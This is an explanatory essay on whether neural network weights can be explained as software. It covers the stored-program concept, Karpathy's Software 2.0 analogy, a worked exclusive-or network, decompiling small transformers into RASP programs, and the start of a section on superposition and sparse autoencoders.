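# Whether a neural network can be explained as software, when its program and its data share the same weights

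## How a neural network mixes program and data

A neural network is a computer system whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic process adjusts until the system does some task well. These networks can write text, recognise speech and play games, but for the most part nobody, including the people who built them, can say how they do it. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the insides of trained networks. They often treat the weights as software that no person wrote, and ask whether someone could explain it the way a programmer explains an unfamiliar program.

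In a payroll program, a programmer can read the rule for calculating tax separately from the list of employees. A trained network stores any rules it has in the same weights as its information, with nothing to show which is which, and this makes it harder to explain as software. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect to recover a readable program from the weights, or at least to split the weights into meaningful pieces. Others doubt that a short explanation exists, or would rather build networks differently from the start. Still others would judge an explanation only by what people can do with it.

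### Instructions and data in one memory

An ordinary program consists of instructions, each of which makes the machine carry out one small operation, such as adding two numbers, copying a number to another place, or jumping to a different instruction if some value is zero. Data are the values the instructions operate on. Some early machines kept the two physically apart. Operators programmed ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, with wires and switches, and the Harvard Mark I read its instructions one at a time from paper tape.

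The design that replaced these machines put instructions and data in a single memory. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 30th* traces the first documented discussion of that idea to a draft report by the mathematician John von Neumann, dated 30 June 1945, on a planned machine called EDVAC. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), by the historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope, shows that the motives were practical. J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, pointed out that some problems need a large program and little data, while others need the reverse. With a shared memory, engineers didn't have to guess how much space to set aside for each. The name "stored-program computer" came a few years later.

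In such a machine, instructions and numbers are both patterns of bits. The pattern 01000001 can stand for the number 65 or the letter A, and on one common family of processors, in 32-bit mode, it is also an instruction to add one to a certain counter. It acts as an instruction only when the processor fetches it to execute it. As a safeguard, Von Neumann's report used one of the 32 bits in each memory location to flag the contents as program or data. A program that wrote to a location flagged as program could change only the address inside the instruction, not the operation. Later designs dropped the flag, so a program could overwrite any part of itself.

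Programmers can still tell program and data apart, partly because they habitually keep them separate. EDVAC as first planned would have had to alter its own instructions to end a loop. Later machines had special instructions for such jobs, and programmers came to regard self-modifying code, in the words of Haigh and colleagues, as "a serious breach of programming etiquette". Most modern languages do not support it. Programmers also have the source code, the text that a person wrote, in which a rule looks clearly different from a list of names. A compiler, which translates source code into a binary (a file of machine instructions), normally puts instructions and constants in different parts of that file. An analyst who has only the binary can find the program by starting at the first instruction and following the jumps, since whatever the processor executes is program.

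The division between program and data depends on the level being considered. A Python script is a program to its author, but data to the Python interpreter, the program that reads and runs it.

### The code that runs a language model

To the computer, a network's weights are plain data. An ordinary program reads them from a file and does arithmetic with them, and that program can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, without any outside library. A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a character or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Karpathy's model works on people's first names. Its 27 tokens are the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start and end of a name, and it has 4,192 weights.

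When the model runs, the program looks up each letter in a table and gets a vector, here a list of 16 numbers. The vector passes through layers, or successive stages of arithmetic. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Like current large language models, microgpt is a transformer, a design with two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. At each position, the network scores the positions so far for relevance and mixes in information from those with high scores. In Karpathy's example, the network is predicting the letter after the second "m" in "emma". The attention layer might give the earlier "e" a high score and bring forward the information that it is a vowel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately,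 through a row of neurons. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so later layers work on a running sum. The program uses the last vector to compute 27 scores, one for each token, and turns the scores into probabilities.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias (also set by training, so it counts as a weight), and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The layer then multiplies the result, called the neuron's activation, by the neuron's outgoing weights and adds the products to the layer's output.

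Training sets the values of the weights, which begin as small random numbers. The training program takes a name from a list, runs the network on it, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave a low probability to the letter that came next. Backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating these adjustments is called gradient descent.

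Over 1,000 such steps, microgpt's loss falls from about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37. The code stays the same throughout training, so any improvement over chance comes from the network's 4,192 weights. Modeling city names or Pokémon names requires only a different list, and Karpathy writes that "the rest of the code doesn't need to change".

Larger systems need more code, chiefly for speed and scale, but their weights grow faster than their code. Another of Karpathy's projects, a small ChatGPT-style system, has around 8,000 lines, including its training code and web interface (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). Even at 100 characters a line, that is less than a megabyte. The 27 billion weights of one mid-sized open model fill 55.6 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*). The short program can carry out whatever the weights encode, roughly as the Python interpreter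 can run any script.

### Weights as machine-written software

Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, had drawn this conclusion in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Software 1.0 is code that a programmer writes line by line. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, such as matching a set of example inputs and outputs, and supplies a rough skeleton, the network's architecture. A search then fills in the rest. In his account, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the trained network is the binary. Much of the idea that weights are software comes from this essay.

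The analogy explains a good deal about how people work with networks. Karpathy noted that when a network fails on a rare case, its developers add examples of that case to the dataset and train again, rather than correcting a line of code.

Karpathy's comparison of a dataset to source code, and of training to compiling, is less useful for explaining how a network works. An ordinary compiler translates written instructions into a binary that, if the compiler works properly, does what the source code prescribes. A dataset contains only examples. A list of names, for instance, may include many names without three consonants in a row, but it doesn't state a rule about consonants. The examples also don't settle how the network should get from input to output. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains that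 the training data specify what the last layer should produce, while the learning algorithm determines how the hidden layers, those between input and output, are used. Someone who has read all of a network's "source code" in Karpathy's sense may therefore still have no idea how the network works. Karpathy acknowledged this, and expected that developers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't.

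There is a further difference, which Karpathy listed as an advantage. A typical network performs the same number of operations whatever the input. In ordinary software, an input takes one branch or another, and an analyst can see which instructions it used and ignore the rest. In a plain network every weight enters the arithmetic every time. (Some recent models are partial exceptions. They contain many alternative blocks of neurons and use a few for each token; the 397-billion-weight model in Willison's comparison uses 17 billion at a time.)

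Karpathy remarked in the essay that writing code directly in weights "is kind of hard (I tried)". It is still hard for people, though it may be getting easier for machines. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reports that *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a paper by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, found that leading language models could interpret and modify a network's raw weights from a text listing of the numbers. This ability does not yet give people an explanation of the weights.

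The software comparison also leaves open whether the weights contain anything that should be called a rule. Karpathy writes in his guide to microgpt that the model "doesn't learn explicit rules" and instead learns a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. A much smaller network shows how hard it can be to tell which of the two a network has learned.

### A network small enough to check by hand

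Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. *Deep Feedforward Networks* uses it as a first example because a purely linear formula cannot compute it; the best such formula gives 0.5 for every input. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The four incoming weights are all 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the outgoing weights are 1 and −2. With an output bias of 0, that makes nine numbers. There are only four possible inputs:

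| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

These weights can be read as a rule: count the ones, and subtract two for each one after the first. They can also be read as a table with four rows, whose contents are in the last column. Both readings give the same output for every input, so the outputs cannot show which is right. Choosing the shorter description would favour the table, which takes four bits to write down, while the network takes nine numbers.

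The activations give some evidence against reading the network as a lookup table. A table would have separate entries for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the network gives both inputs the same activations, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so nothing after the first layer distinguishes them. A table would also grow much faster than a rule. For longer inputs, exclusive-or tests whether the number of ones is odd. With thirty inputs, the table would need more than a billion rows, while the rule would still fit in one sentence. However, the neuron h2 is active only for (1, 1), so the network could also be described as a mix of the two, with a rule, "add the inputs", and a single stored exception.

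Now take a neuron in the MLP layer of a language model. Suppose that it has two inputs: c is 1 when the text asks for a capital city, f is 1 when the text concerns France, and each is otherwise 0. The neuron computes

a = ReLU(c + f − 1)

and its outgoing weights are such that, when a is 1, the score of the token "Paris" goes up. After "The capital of France is", both inputs are 1, so a = 1 and the neuron writes "Paris". After "The capital of Italy is", c is 1 and f is 0, so a = 0 and it writes nothing. This neuron is invented, and a real network may spread such a fact over many neurons. Its arithmetic, though, is that of h2 exactly, with the same incoming weights and the same bias.

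Most people would say that h2 is part of a procedure, a rule the network applies to many inputs, and that the Paris neuron stores a fact, which only a few inputs need. Neither the weights nor edits to them show this difference. Changing the outgoing weight of h2 from −2 to −1 makes the network compute "or" instead of exclusive-or, because the last row now gives 2 − 1 = 1. Replacing the outgoing weights of the Paris neuron with ones that raise the score of "Lyon" makes the model name Lyon as the French capital. The first edit alters a procedure and the second alters a fact, but both are the same kind of operation on weights. Researchers have looked by experiment for a way to tell facts from procedures in trained networks. If there is one, it has to rest on something other than the form of a single neuron, such as how many different inputs depend on that neuron.

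The exclusive-or network also shows that the weights say less than they seem to. Multiply both incoming weights of h1 by 3, and its outgoing weight, which was 1, becomes 1/3:

h1′ = ReLU(3·x1 + 3·x2)

y = (1/3)·h1′ − 2·h2

For the input (1, 1), h1′ is 6, a third of that is 2, and y is again 2 − 2 = 0. The other rows also give the correct output, because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z) for every z. Any positive number would work in place of 3 (for a neuron with a bias, the bias must be multiplied by the same number), so infinitely many sets of weights give the same function. A reader can therefore learn little about how much a neuron matters from the size of a weight alone. Swapping the two neurons, each with its own weights, also leaves the function unchanged.

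The textbook's original weights were chosen for clarity rather than learned through training. Training could reach them or any of the equivalent solutions, depending on its random starting values, but according to the textbook it would usually not find such clean values in practice.

### Three things called data

Arguments about program and data in neural networks are easy to muddle because people use "data" for at least three things. Training data are the examples that training uses to set the weights. For microgpt, these are a list of 32,033 names, which the network no longer needs once it is trained. Stored facts are information the weights retain, such as the capital of France. Inputs are what a user gives the trained network, such as the words "The capital of France is", and they exist inside the network as activations.

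Stored facts need not be copies of training data. Microgpt trains on one name in each of its 1,000 steps, so it never uses about 31,000 of the names on its list. After training, the names it produces include "vialan" and "keylen". An input to a network corresponds to a file that a user opens in ordinary software, and a stored fact corresponds to a table of constants that comes with the program. Training data have no obvious counterpart, except in Karpathy's analogy, where they are the source code.

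A neural network's weights mix its program with the facts it has stored. Its inputs come from outside and are separate from the weights, although an input to a language model can itself contain instructions, such as a request to translate the sentence that follows.

### What is already known about a network

A system can be mysterious even when anyone with the file can read every number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this using three levels, published by the vision scientist David Marr in 1982, at which one can describe a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical form in which those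 steps take place.

For the small network above, the computational level is exclusive-or. The algorithmic level is "count the 1s and subtract 2 for each 1 after the first", if that reading is right. The implementation level is nine numbers and the multiplications and additions that a chip performs with them.

Researchers already have the implementation level of a neural network, whatever its size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers know "essentially all there is to know formally" about it, and compare them to a physicist who could see every particle in the universe and move each atom at will. An experimenter can measure any activation exactly, change it, and run the same experiment again with the same result. Few natural sciences allow nearly this much access and control, but having it does not explain why the network answers as it does.

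Researchers partly understand a neural network at the computational level. They know the goal of training, which for a language model is at first to predict the next token, and they can find the output for any input by running the network. But they do not know in general which function the network has learned. For example, a model that adds numbers of any length correctly and one that adds correctly only up to six digits may pass the same arithmetic test.

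When people ask whether a network can be explained as software, they are mostly asking about the algorithmic level. Rescaling h1 changes the implementation but not the algorithm. The rule and the four-row table describe the same function and the same nine numbers, and differ only in the algorithm they attribute to the network.

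## The view that trained networks contain programs that can be written out

The most optimistic view of the algorithmic level is that a trained network already contains a program, which researchers can recover from the weights much as a reverse engineer works out what an unfamiliar binary does. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps "in a format as explicit as pseudocode", the half-formal notation programmers use to outline an algorithm. For years this was mainly a hope, but a method published in 2026 can now produce such specifications for some small transformers. Its successes and failures are the most direct test of the view so far.

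### The network as a compiled binary

Karpathy had already likened a trained network to a binary. Chris Olah, who helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability, takes up the comparison in his essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), from the perspective of someone who has to read the binary. He compares the weights to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron (or a fixed combination of neurons) to a variable.

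Olah's main argument is about the number of possible inputs, which grows so fast with input size (exponentially) that nobody can understand a network by going through them one at a time. The same is true of ordinary software, but programmers can understand it because the code describes its behaviour without listing every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are very large too, and reverse engineers often manage to understand those. Olah argues that considering only realistic inputs, which he once thought was enough, doesn't solve the problem because they still vary in far too many ways. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

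This argument doesn't show that the network has a readable description, only that it has a finite one, which everyone already accepts because the weights are one. People wrote the operating system out of parts that made sense to them, but those who expect readable parts in a network need another reason. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave one in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, saying that the structure is there "because the model learns an algorithm". Experiments can test this claim about what training produces.

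Olah said the work would be hard. *Faultless* (2026), a paper on checking decompilers, points out that even ordinary decompilation is difficult because compilation throws information away. A reverse engineer usually doesn't have the variables' names, for example, and a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Before working out what a variable stands for, the reverse engineer has to work out which stretches of memory form one. Olah thinks this is the central task for networks too, because a weight only describes how one activation affects another, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. He would rather work on a program written as one giant function than one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables.

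He acknowledged one way around the problem. Where a network's operations are linear, a researcher can multiply them together and describe everything in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, which people already understand, without interpreting the activations in between. The 2026 method relies on this approach.

### RASP, Tracr and MIPS

A decompiler needs a language to translate into. For transformers, that language came from theorists who wanted to know what the design could compute. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. As Kwon and Rager (2024), in *RASP*, explain, its designers tested whether a RASP program for a task could predict how many layers and attention heads a transformer would need for it. (An attention layer usually contains several heads,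 each with its own way of scoring positions for relevance.)

RASP has three main operations. "Select" specifies, for every pair of positions in a text, whether one receives information from the other. "Aggregate" averages a value over the selected positions. An elementwise operation computes something at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, a RASP program can find what share of the text so far is the letter "a" by marking each "a" with 1 and everything else with 0, selecting every position up to the current one, and averaging the marks. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

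In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers know the correct explanation of each compiled network in advance, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. They can also use the compiled networks as training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen generated a large set of programs paired with their compiled weights and trained a model on the pairs, as a first step towards turning weights back into code.

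Success on compiled networks is weak evidence about trained ones, since a compiled network contains a program because someone put it there. Compiled networks also look different from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions that Tracr's networks use only "hard" attention, in which a head either attends to a position or ignores it, and often have more layers than they need.

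*Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, describes MIPS, a system that tries to extract programs from trained networks. It was applied to small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a vector of activations from each step to the next. MIPS tried to rewrite those vectors as whole numbers. If that worked, the network could be treated as a machine with a countable set of states. MIPS then searched for a simple formula in integers or true-or-false logic that gave the same transitions, and wrote it out as Python. It found a program for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The whole numbers supplied the variables that Olah had said a reverse engineer must find first, but this depends on the network's activations corresponding closely to whole numbers.

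### Translating a transformer exactly

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompile transformers trained in the standard way. They use small versions of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) with one, two or four layers. Their method first translates the whole network into a program, without trying to make the program readable, and then cuts it down.

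The target language is a dialect of RASP called D-RASP, for "Decompiled RASP". It keeps the graded attention of real transformers, in which a head attends to many positions in different proportions. Every program starts with two variables, "token" and "pos". At each position, "token" is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is there, and "pos" marks the position in the same way.

The network itself turns these into a vector E·token + P·pos, where E and P are tables of weights. An attention head then computes how relevant position j is to position i by multiplying the two positions' vectors with a further matrix of weights, M:

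score(i, j) = (E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ M (E·tokenⱼ + P·posⱼ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, for token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first is

tokenᵢᵀ (EᵀME) tokenⱼ

and the matrix in its brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. An entry gives the score that one particular token contributes when it meets another. The network's internal coordinates have dropped out, so nobody needs to work out what its neurons stand for. Each of the four terms becomes one "select" line of the program.

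Later layers work the same way but also receive the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. Huang and colleagues give a separate variable to each path that information can take through the network. They represent an MLP layer as an elementwise operation, which they treat as a black box for now. At the end, a "project" line converts each variable into scores for the next token, and the program adds up these scores.

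Layer normalisation prevents this multiplying out. Before each layer, it subtracts the average from a vector and divides the result by the vector's spread. The vector (1, 3) has an average of 2 and a spread of 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). The vector (10, 30) has an average of 20 and a spread of 10, so it also becomes (−1, 1). Because the divisor changes with the input, the normalised sum of two vectors is not the sum of their normalised versions, and the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed number can replace the spread at each such step without noticeably changing what the network does. They cite Luca Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to work without the varying divisor, with little loss in performance.

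Huang and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds exactly, the translated program gives the same outputs as the network for every input the network can take.

The written-out program is also long. One of the networks learned to find the most frequent letter in a string, using a single layer with four heads. It starts with two variables, so each head needs six lines: four select lines (one for each pairing of variables) and two aggregate lines. The four heads take 24 lines and add two variables each, which brings the number of variables to ten. Splitting the MLP layer into a separate function for each variable adds ten lines and ten more variables. Each of the resulting 20 variables needs a project line, and a constant and the final prediction take one line each. The total is 24 + 10 + 20 + 2 = 56 lines.

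Another network for the same task had four such layers. Each of them multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of pairings grows with the square:

| Layer | Variables entering it | Select lines in its four heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 |

With the other lines added, the translation is 16,201,616 lines long. It is a faithful program in a language people can read, but it explains nothing. An exact translation is easy to produce, so the case for the view depends on how much of the program researchers can discard.

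### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues remove lines by a form of ablation. They place an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces whatever flows along that connection with a constant, which carries no information about the input. They then train the gates and constants together, penalising each open gate and any difference between the output probabilities of the cut-down network and the original. Changing the balance between the two penalties gives programs of different lengths.

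The process first prunes connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then the separate paths that survive, and finally the individual pairings in the attention scores, without ever writing out the 16 million lines.

To check a program, they measure how often its most probable tokens match the network's at every position that was scored in training. A single different token in a long answer makes the whole answer a miss. They accept a decompilation if it matches at least 90% of the time, and keep the shortest program that meets this threshold. They say they chose the threshold "based on common sense".

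The surviving lines still contain tables of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace each table with an entry from a library of named patterns, called primitives. The pattern "k==q" selects positions with the same content as the current position, and "k==q−1" selects the position just before it. For MLP layers, one primitive keeps the largest entry of a list and sets the rest to zero. They keep a replacement if the program still matches the network nearly as well as before. Where no primitive fits, they simplify the learned table by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers.

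In the published programs, this last step replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations with primitives. For the rest, a person has to look at a heat map of the table, or at examples of what an MLP function does, and describe the pattern. Two of the programs also fell below the 90% threshold after primitives were substituted, one for a counting task (from 94% to 86%) and one for finding three majorities in interleaved strings (from 92% to 80%). Other networks for the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above the threshold.

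### Two decompiled programs

For the most frequent letter, both translations, of 56 lines and of 16,201,616, shrink to the same three steps:

1. a1 = the average of "token" over all positions so far
2. scores = a1, with each letter's entry counting towards that letter
3. prediction = the scores turned into probabilities

Suppose the string is "babc". With a marker at the start and a separator at the end, there are six positions. The average of the token lists is 2/6 for "b" and 1/6 each for "a", "c" and the two markers. The second step ignores the markers, so the program answers "b", which has the highest score. The program matches the one-layer network on 99% of inputs, and the program for the four-layer network matches that network slightly more often.

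It was unclear whether the exclusive-or network should be read as a rule or a table. Here, the inputs are strings of up to 150 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, so there are far too many for a table, and the program doesn't contain one. The program also leaves out differences in the weights that don't affect the method. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for this task from different random starting values, pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program.

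Copying a list in which no token occurs twice requires a slightly more complex program. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, the network must write 14, 23, 6, 9 and then an end marker. In the first step of the extracted program, each position fetches the token just before it, using "k==q−1". In the second step, each position uses "k==q" to select the positions whose fetched token matches its own token, and outputs the token found there.

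Suppose the network has just written 23. Only one position in the list has 23 as its preceding token, and it holds 6, so the program writes 6. It then finds 9 in the same way. Separate entries for the markers make the program begin with 14, and a constant favouring the end marker makes it stop when no other token scores well. The task forbids repeats because if 23 occurred twice in the list, the lookup would blend its two different successors.

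Other researchers had found this mechanism in language models by hand some years earlier and named it an induction head. They described it as a circuit, a set of heads and the connections between them. Huang and colleagues argue that a program describes this mechanism better. The token to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit drawn position by position needs a connection from every position and must be redrawn for each list length, while a single line of the program covers all of these cases.

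Some of the programs contain tricks that a programmer might not have thought of. One network had to recognise strings of brackets nested at most four deep. Attention computes averages, so it gives the fractions of opening and closing brackets rather than their numbers. But the start marker occurs once in every string, so its fraction can serve as a unit. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the fraction of opening brackets exceeds that of closing ones by less than four times the fraction of start markers. MLP functions that match no primitive make this comparison, which Huang and colleagues worked out from examples.

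### Which networks gave up a program

The networks were all trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues then tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some still performed well, which researchers call length generalisation, while the performance of others fell sharply. Earlier theoretical work had proposed that if a short RASP program exists for a task, a transformer trained on short examples should handle longer ones. One possible explanation is that the network has learned that program. If so, decompilation should work on the networks that generalise and fail on the others.

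The results mostly follow this pattern. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and copying, at least one network handled longer inputs, and the method decompiled every network that did. It failed on the networks that did not, including all those trained on the other three tasks: binary addition, copying with free repeats, and telling whether the number of ones is odd. The second set of tests used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "ones and zeros in alternation". Networks handled longer strings in 14 of these languages, and the method decompiled networks for 9 of those 14 and for none of the other three.

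Comparisons between networks trained on the same task are the most informative, because the difficulty stays the same. Two networks trained to copy without repeats were both perfect on short lists, but on lists of 101 to 150 tokens, one scored 99.1% and the other 0%. Only the first yielded a program, which is the one above. This supports the idea that networks can solve the same task either by a general procedure or by something messier.

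The pattern has exceptions in both directions. In the experiment that trained ten networks per task from different random starting values, the method decompiled two of the networks for interleaved majorities, although none of the ten met the standard for length generalisation. All ten networks trained to copy lists in which no pair of neighbours repeats met that standard, but the method decompiled only seven of them.

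### Whether failure can count against the view

Huang and colleagues say that nobody should expect to decompile a network that does not generalise. They view such a case "not as a failure of the method, but as an interesting scientific insight". But no result could count against the view that networks contain programs if a readable program confirms it and an unreadable result shows only that that particular network contained none.

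This is a fair complaint about the broad claim that trained networks contain programs. The narrower claim, that networks which generalise to longer inputs do so by running short programs, can be tested. A network that generalises but resists decompilation counts against it, and this happened with five of the formal languages. For one of them, the set of strings that never contain three zeros in a row, the network was right on every test string at every length, but the method produced no program even though the rule is simple. The method also decompiled a network for strings of even length, but not one for strings whose length is a multiple of four.

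Huang and colleagues trace these cases to layer normalisation. The networks seem to depend on its varying divisor, which D-RASP cannot express. That is plausible, but it means decompilation can fail for at least two reasons. The network may have no short program, or it may have one that D-RASP cannot state. When the researchers left normalisation in place and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, so the language is probably not the only obstacle. For one of the five, a task that tests whether a network can remember the last value written, theory had predicted that a dialect closely related to D-RASP could not express the solution. Because the prediction came first, this case is better evidence of a limit in the language than a failure explained only afterwards.

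The method also has a problem with networks that break down on long inputs. The program has to match the network on everything up to length 150, including its mistakes, which may be erratic even where the network's normal operation is simple. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required a match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable, so these three probably did have a compact procedure for the inputs they had trained on. The other three still could not be decompiled, even on inputs they almost always got right. They are the study's best evidence that a network can do a task well without any short program that this method can find.

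### Written networks and trained ones

Takehi and colleagues, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could read and edit raw weights and could also write the weights of small game-playing networks without training. In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the weight-writing in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, then tried the reverse. They gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of the game Breakout and the weights of a network Astra had written to play it, and asked for equivalent Python. The models could analyse the numbers but could not run the network. Both wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

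The two readings also matched each other and the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

Like Tracr's output, this network contained a program because its author had put one in. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas training makes nearly all of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues also had the two models decompile written networks that played badly, including one that averaged a single point, and the Python matched those in every tested state too. So if a trained network fails on long inputs and is also hard to decompile, its errors alone don't explain the difficulty.

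Trained game-playing networks were much harder to read than the written ones. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights. It worked out where things were on the board, such as the nine holes in a version of Whac-A-Mole, but mostly missed how the games worked. In that game, it never found which action whacks a mole. The layout is easy to recover. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python can draw it from the first layer, because each input is labelled with a square of the board and a type of object. Astra had no tools when it read the trained networks, so the comparison with the written ones is not quite even. Still, nobody has yet recovered a program that matches one of these trained networks move for move.

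### Why a language model is probably not a short program

Huang and colleagues think it "unlikely" that their method will turn a whole language model into a short program, because the training text is so varied and the model has to absorb grammar and knowledge of the world as well as procedures.

The decompiled networks were trained on tasks that require almost no knowledge, but some of their programs still include a table that the network had to learn entry by entry. In the counting task, a network continues from 12 to 13, 14 and so on. To the network, "12" and "13" are unrelated symbols, so its weights store the successor of each number separately. The decompiled program shows these successors as a table of about 150 rows, which is readable only because the entries form a diagonal that a person can sum up as "the next number". A table that linked countries to their capitals would have no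 such pattern, so the program would have to list every entry.

Recognising images raises a similar difficulty. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra, without showing it any example images, to write a network that reads handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same design reaches 97%. Astra could write down rules about strokes and loops, but much of what the trained network uses must come from the details of its 60,000 training images, and nobody has a short rule that replaces those details.

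Size is also a problem. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By the count that gave 56 lines for the one-layer network, its exact translation would need more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but it helps only if a small part of the network can reproduce the network's behaviour. There is little reason to expect that for a model that does thousands of things.

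Huang and colleagues think it more plausible that a language model contains separate short programs for particular jobs. Their main example is the induction head, because researchers had found it in real language models before the decompiler recovered it from a small one. Extracting such a program automatically would require isolating the part of the model that does the job from everything else stored in the same weights. Their method has not yet had to do this.

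## The view that a network's weights divide into meaningful parts

A language model could be explainable without being a short program. Programmers can't hold a whole operating system in mind at once, so they study one function at a time and rely on most of the system having little to do with it. If a network's weights divided into similar parts, each with a job a person could describe and each needed for only some inputs, researchers could explain the network part by part. Facts stored in one part, such as the names of capital cities, would then not stop researchers from understanding a procedure stored in another.

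A network's weights might divide into meaningful parts even though every weight enters the arithmetic for every input, because a weight can do so without changing the answer. For example, the invented Paris neuron has an activation of 0 after "The capital of Italy is", so deleting it would not change the answer for that input. The task is to divide the weights so that, for any one input, most of the parts can be deleted without changing the answer.

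### Neurons, superposition and second models

Neurons are the obvious parts to try, but researchers who examined image networks found many neurons that responded to things with no apparent connection. They called these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons.

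To see how concepts could overlap, suppose a network has only two activations to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To detect A, a later neuron measures how far the activations point in A's direction. The result is 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is, and a ReLU turns −0.5 into 0. When A and B occur together, the neuron gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. This seldom happens if the concepts are rare, so the network can represent the third concept with few errors. But a researcher who looks only at the first activation will find that it responds to all three concepts.

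Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise. For example, two concepts might have directions at right angles, with no overlap, but lie diagonally across two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both concepts.

Still, many researchers concluded that they had to untangle the concepts before studying a network, and they trained a second model to do it. A sparse autoencoder has one very wide layer and learns to rebuild a network's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, also with few units active. These units are often easier to describe than the original neurons.

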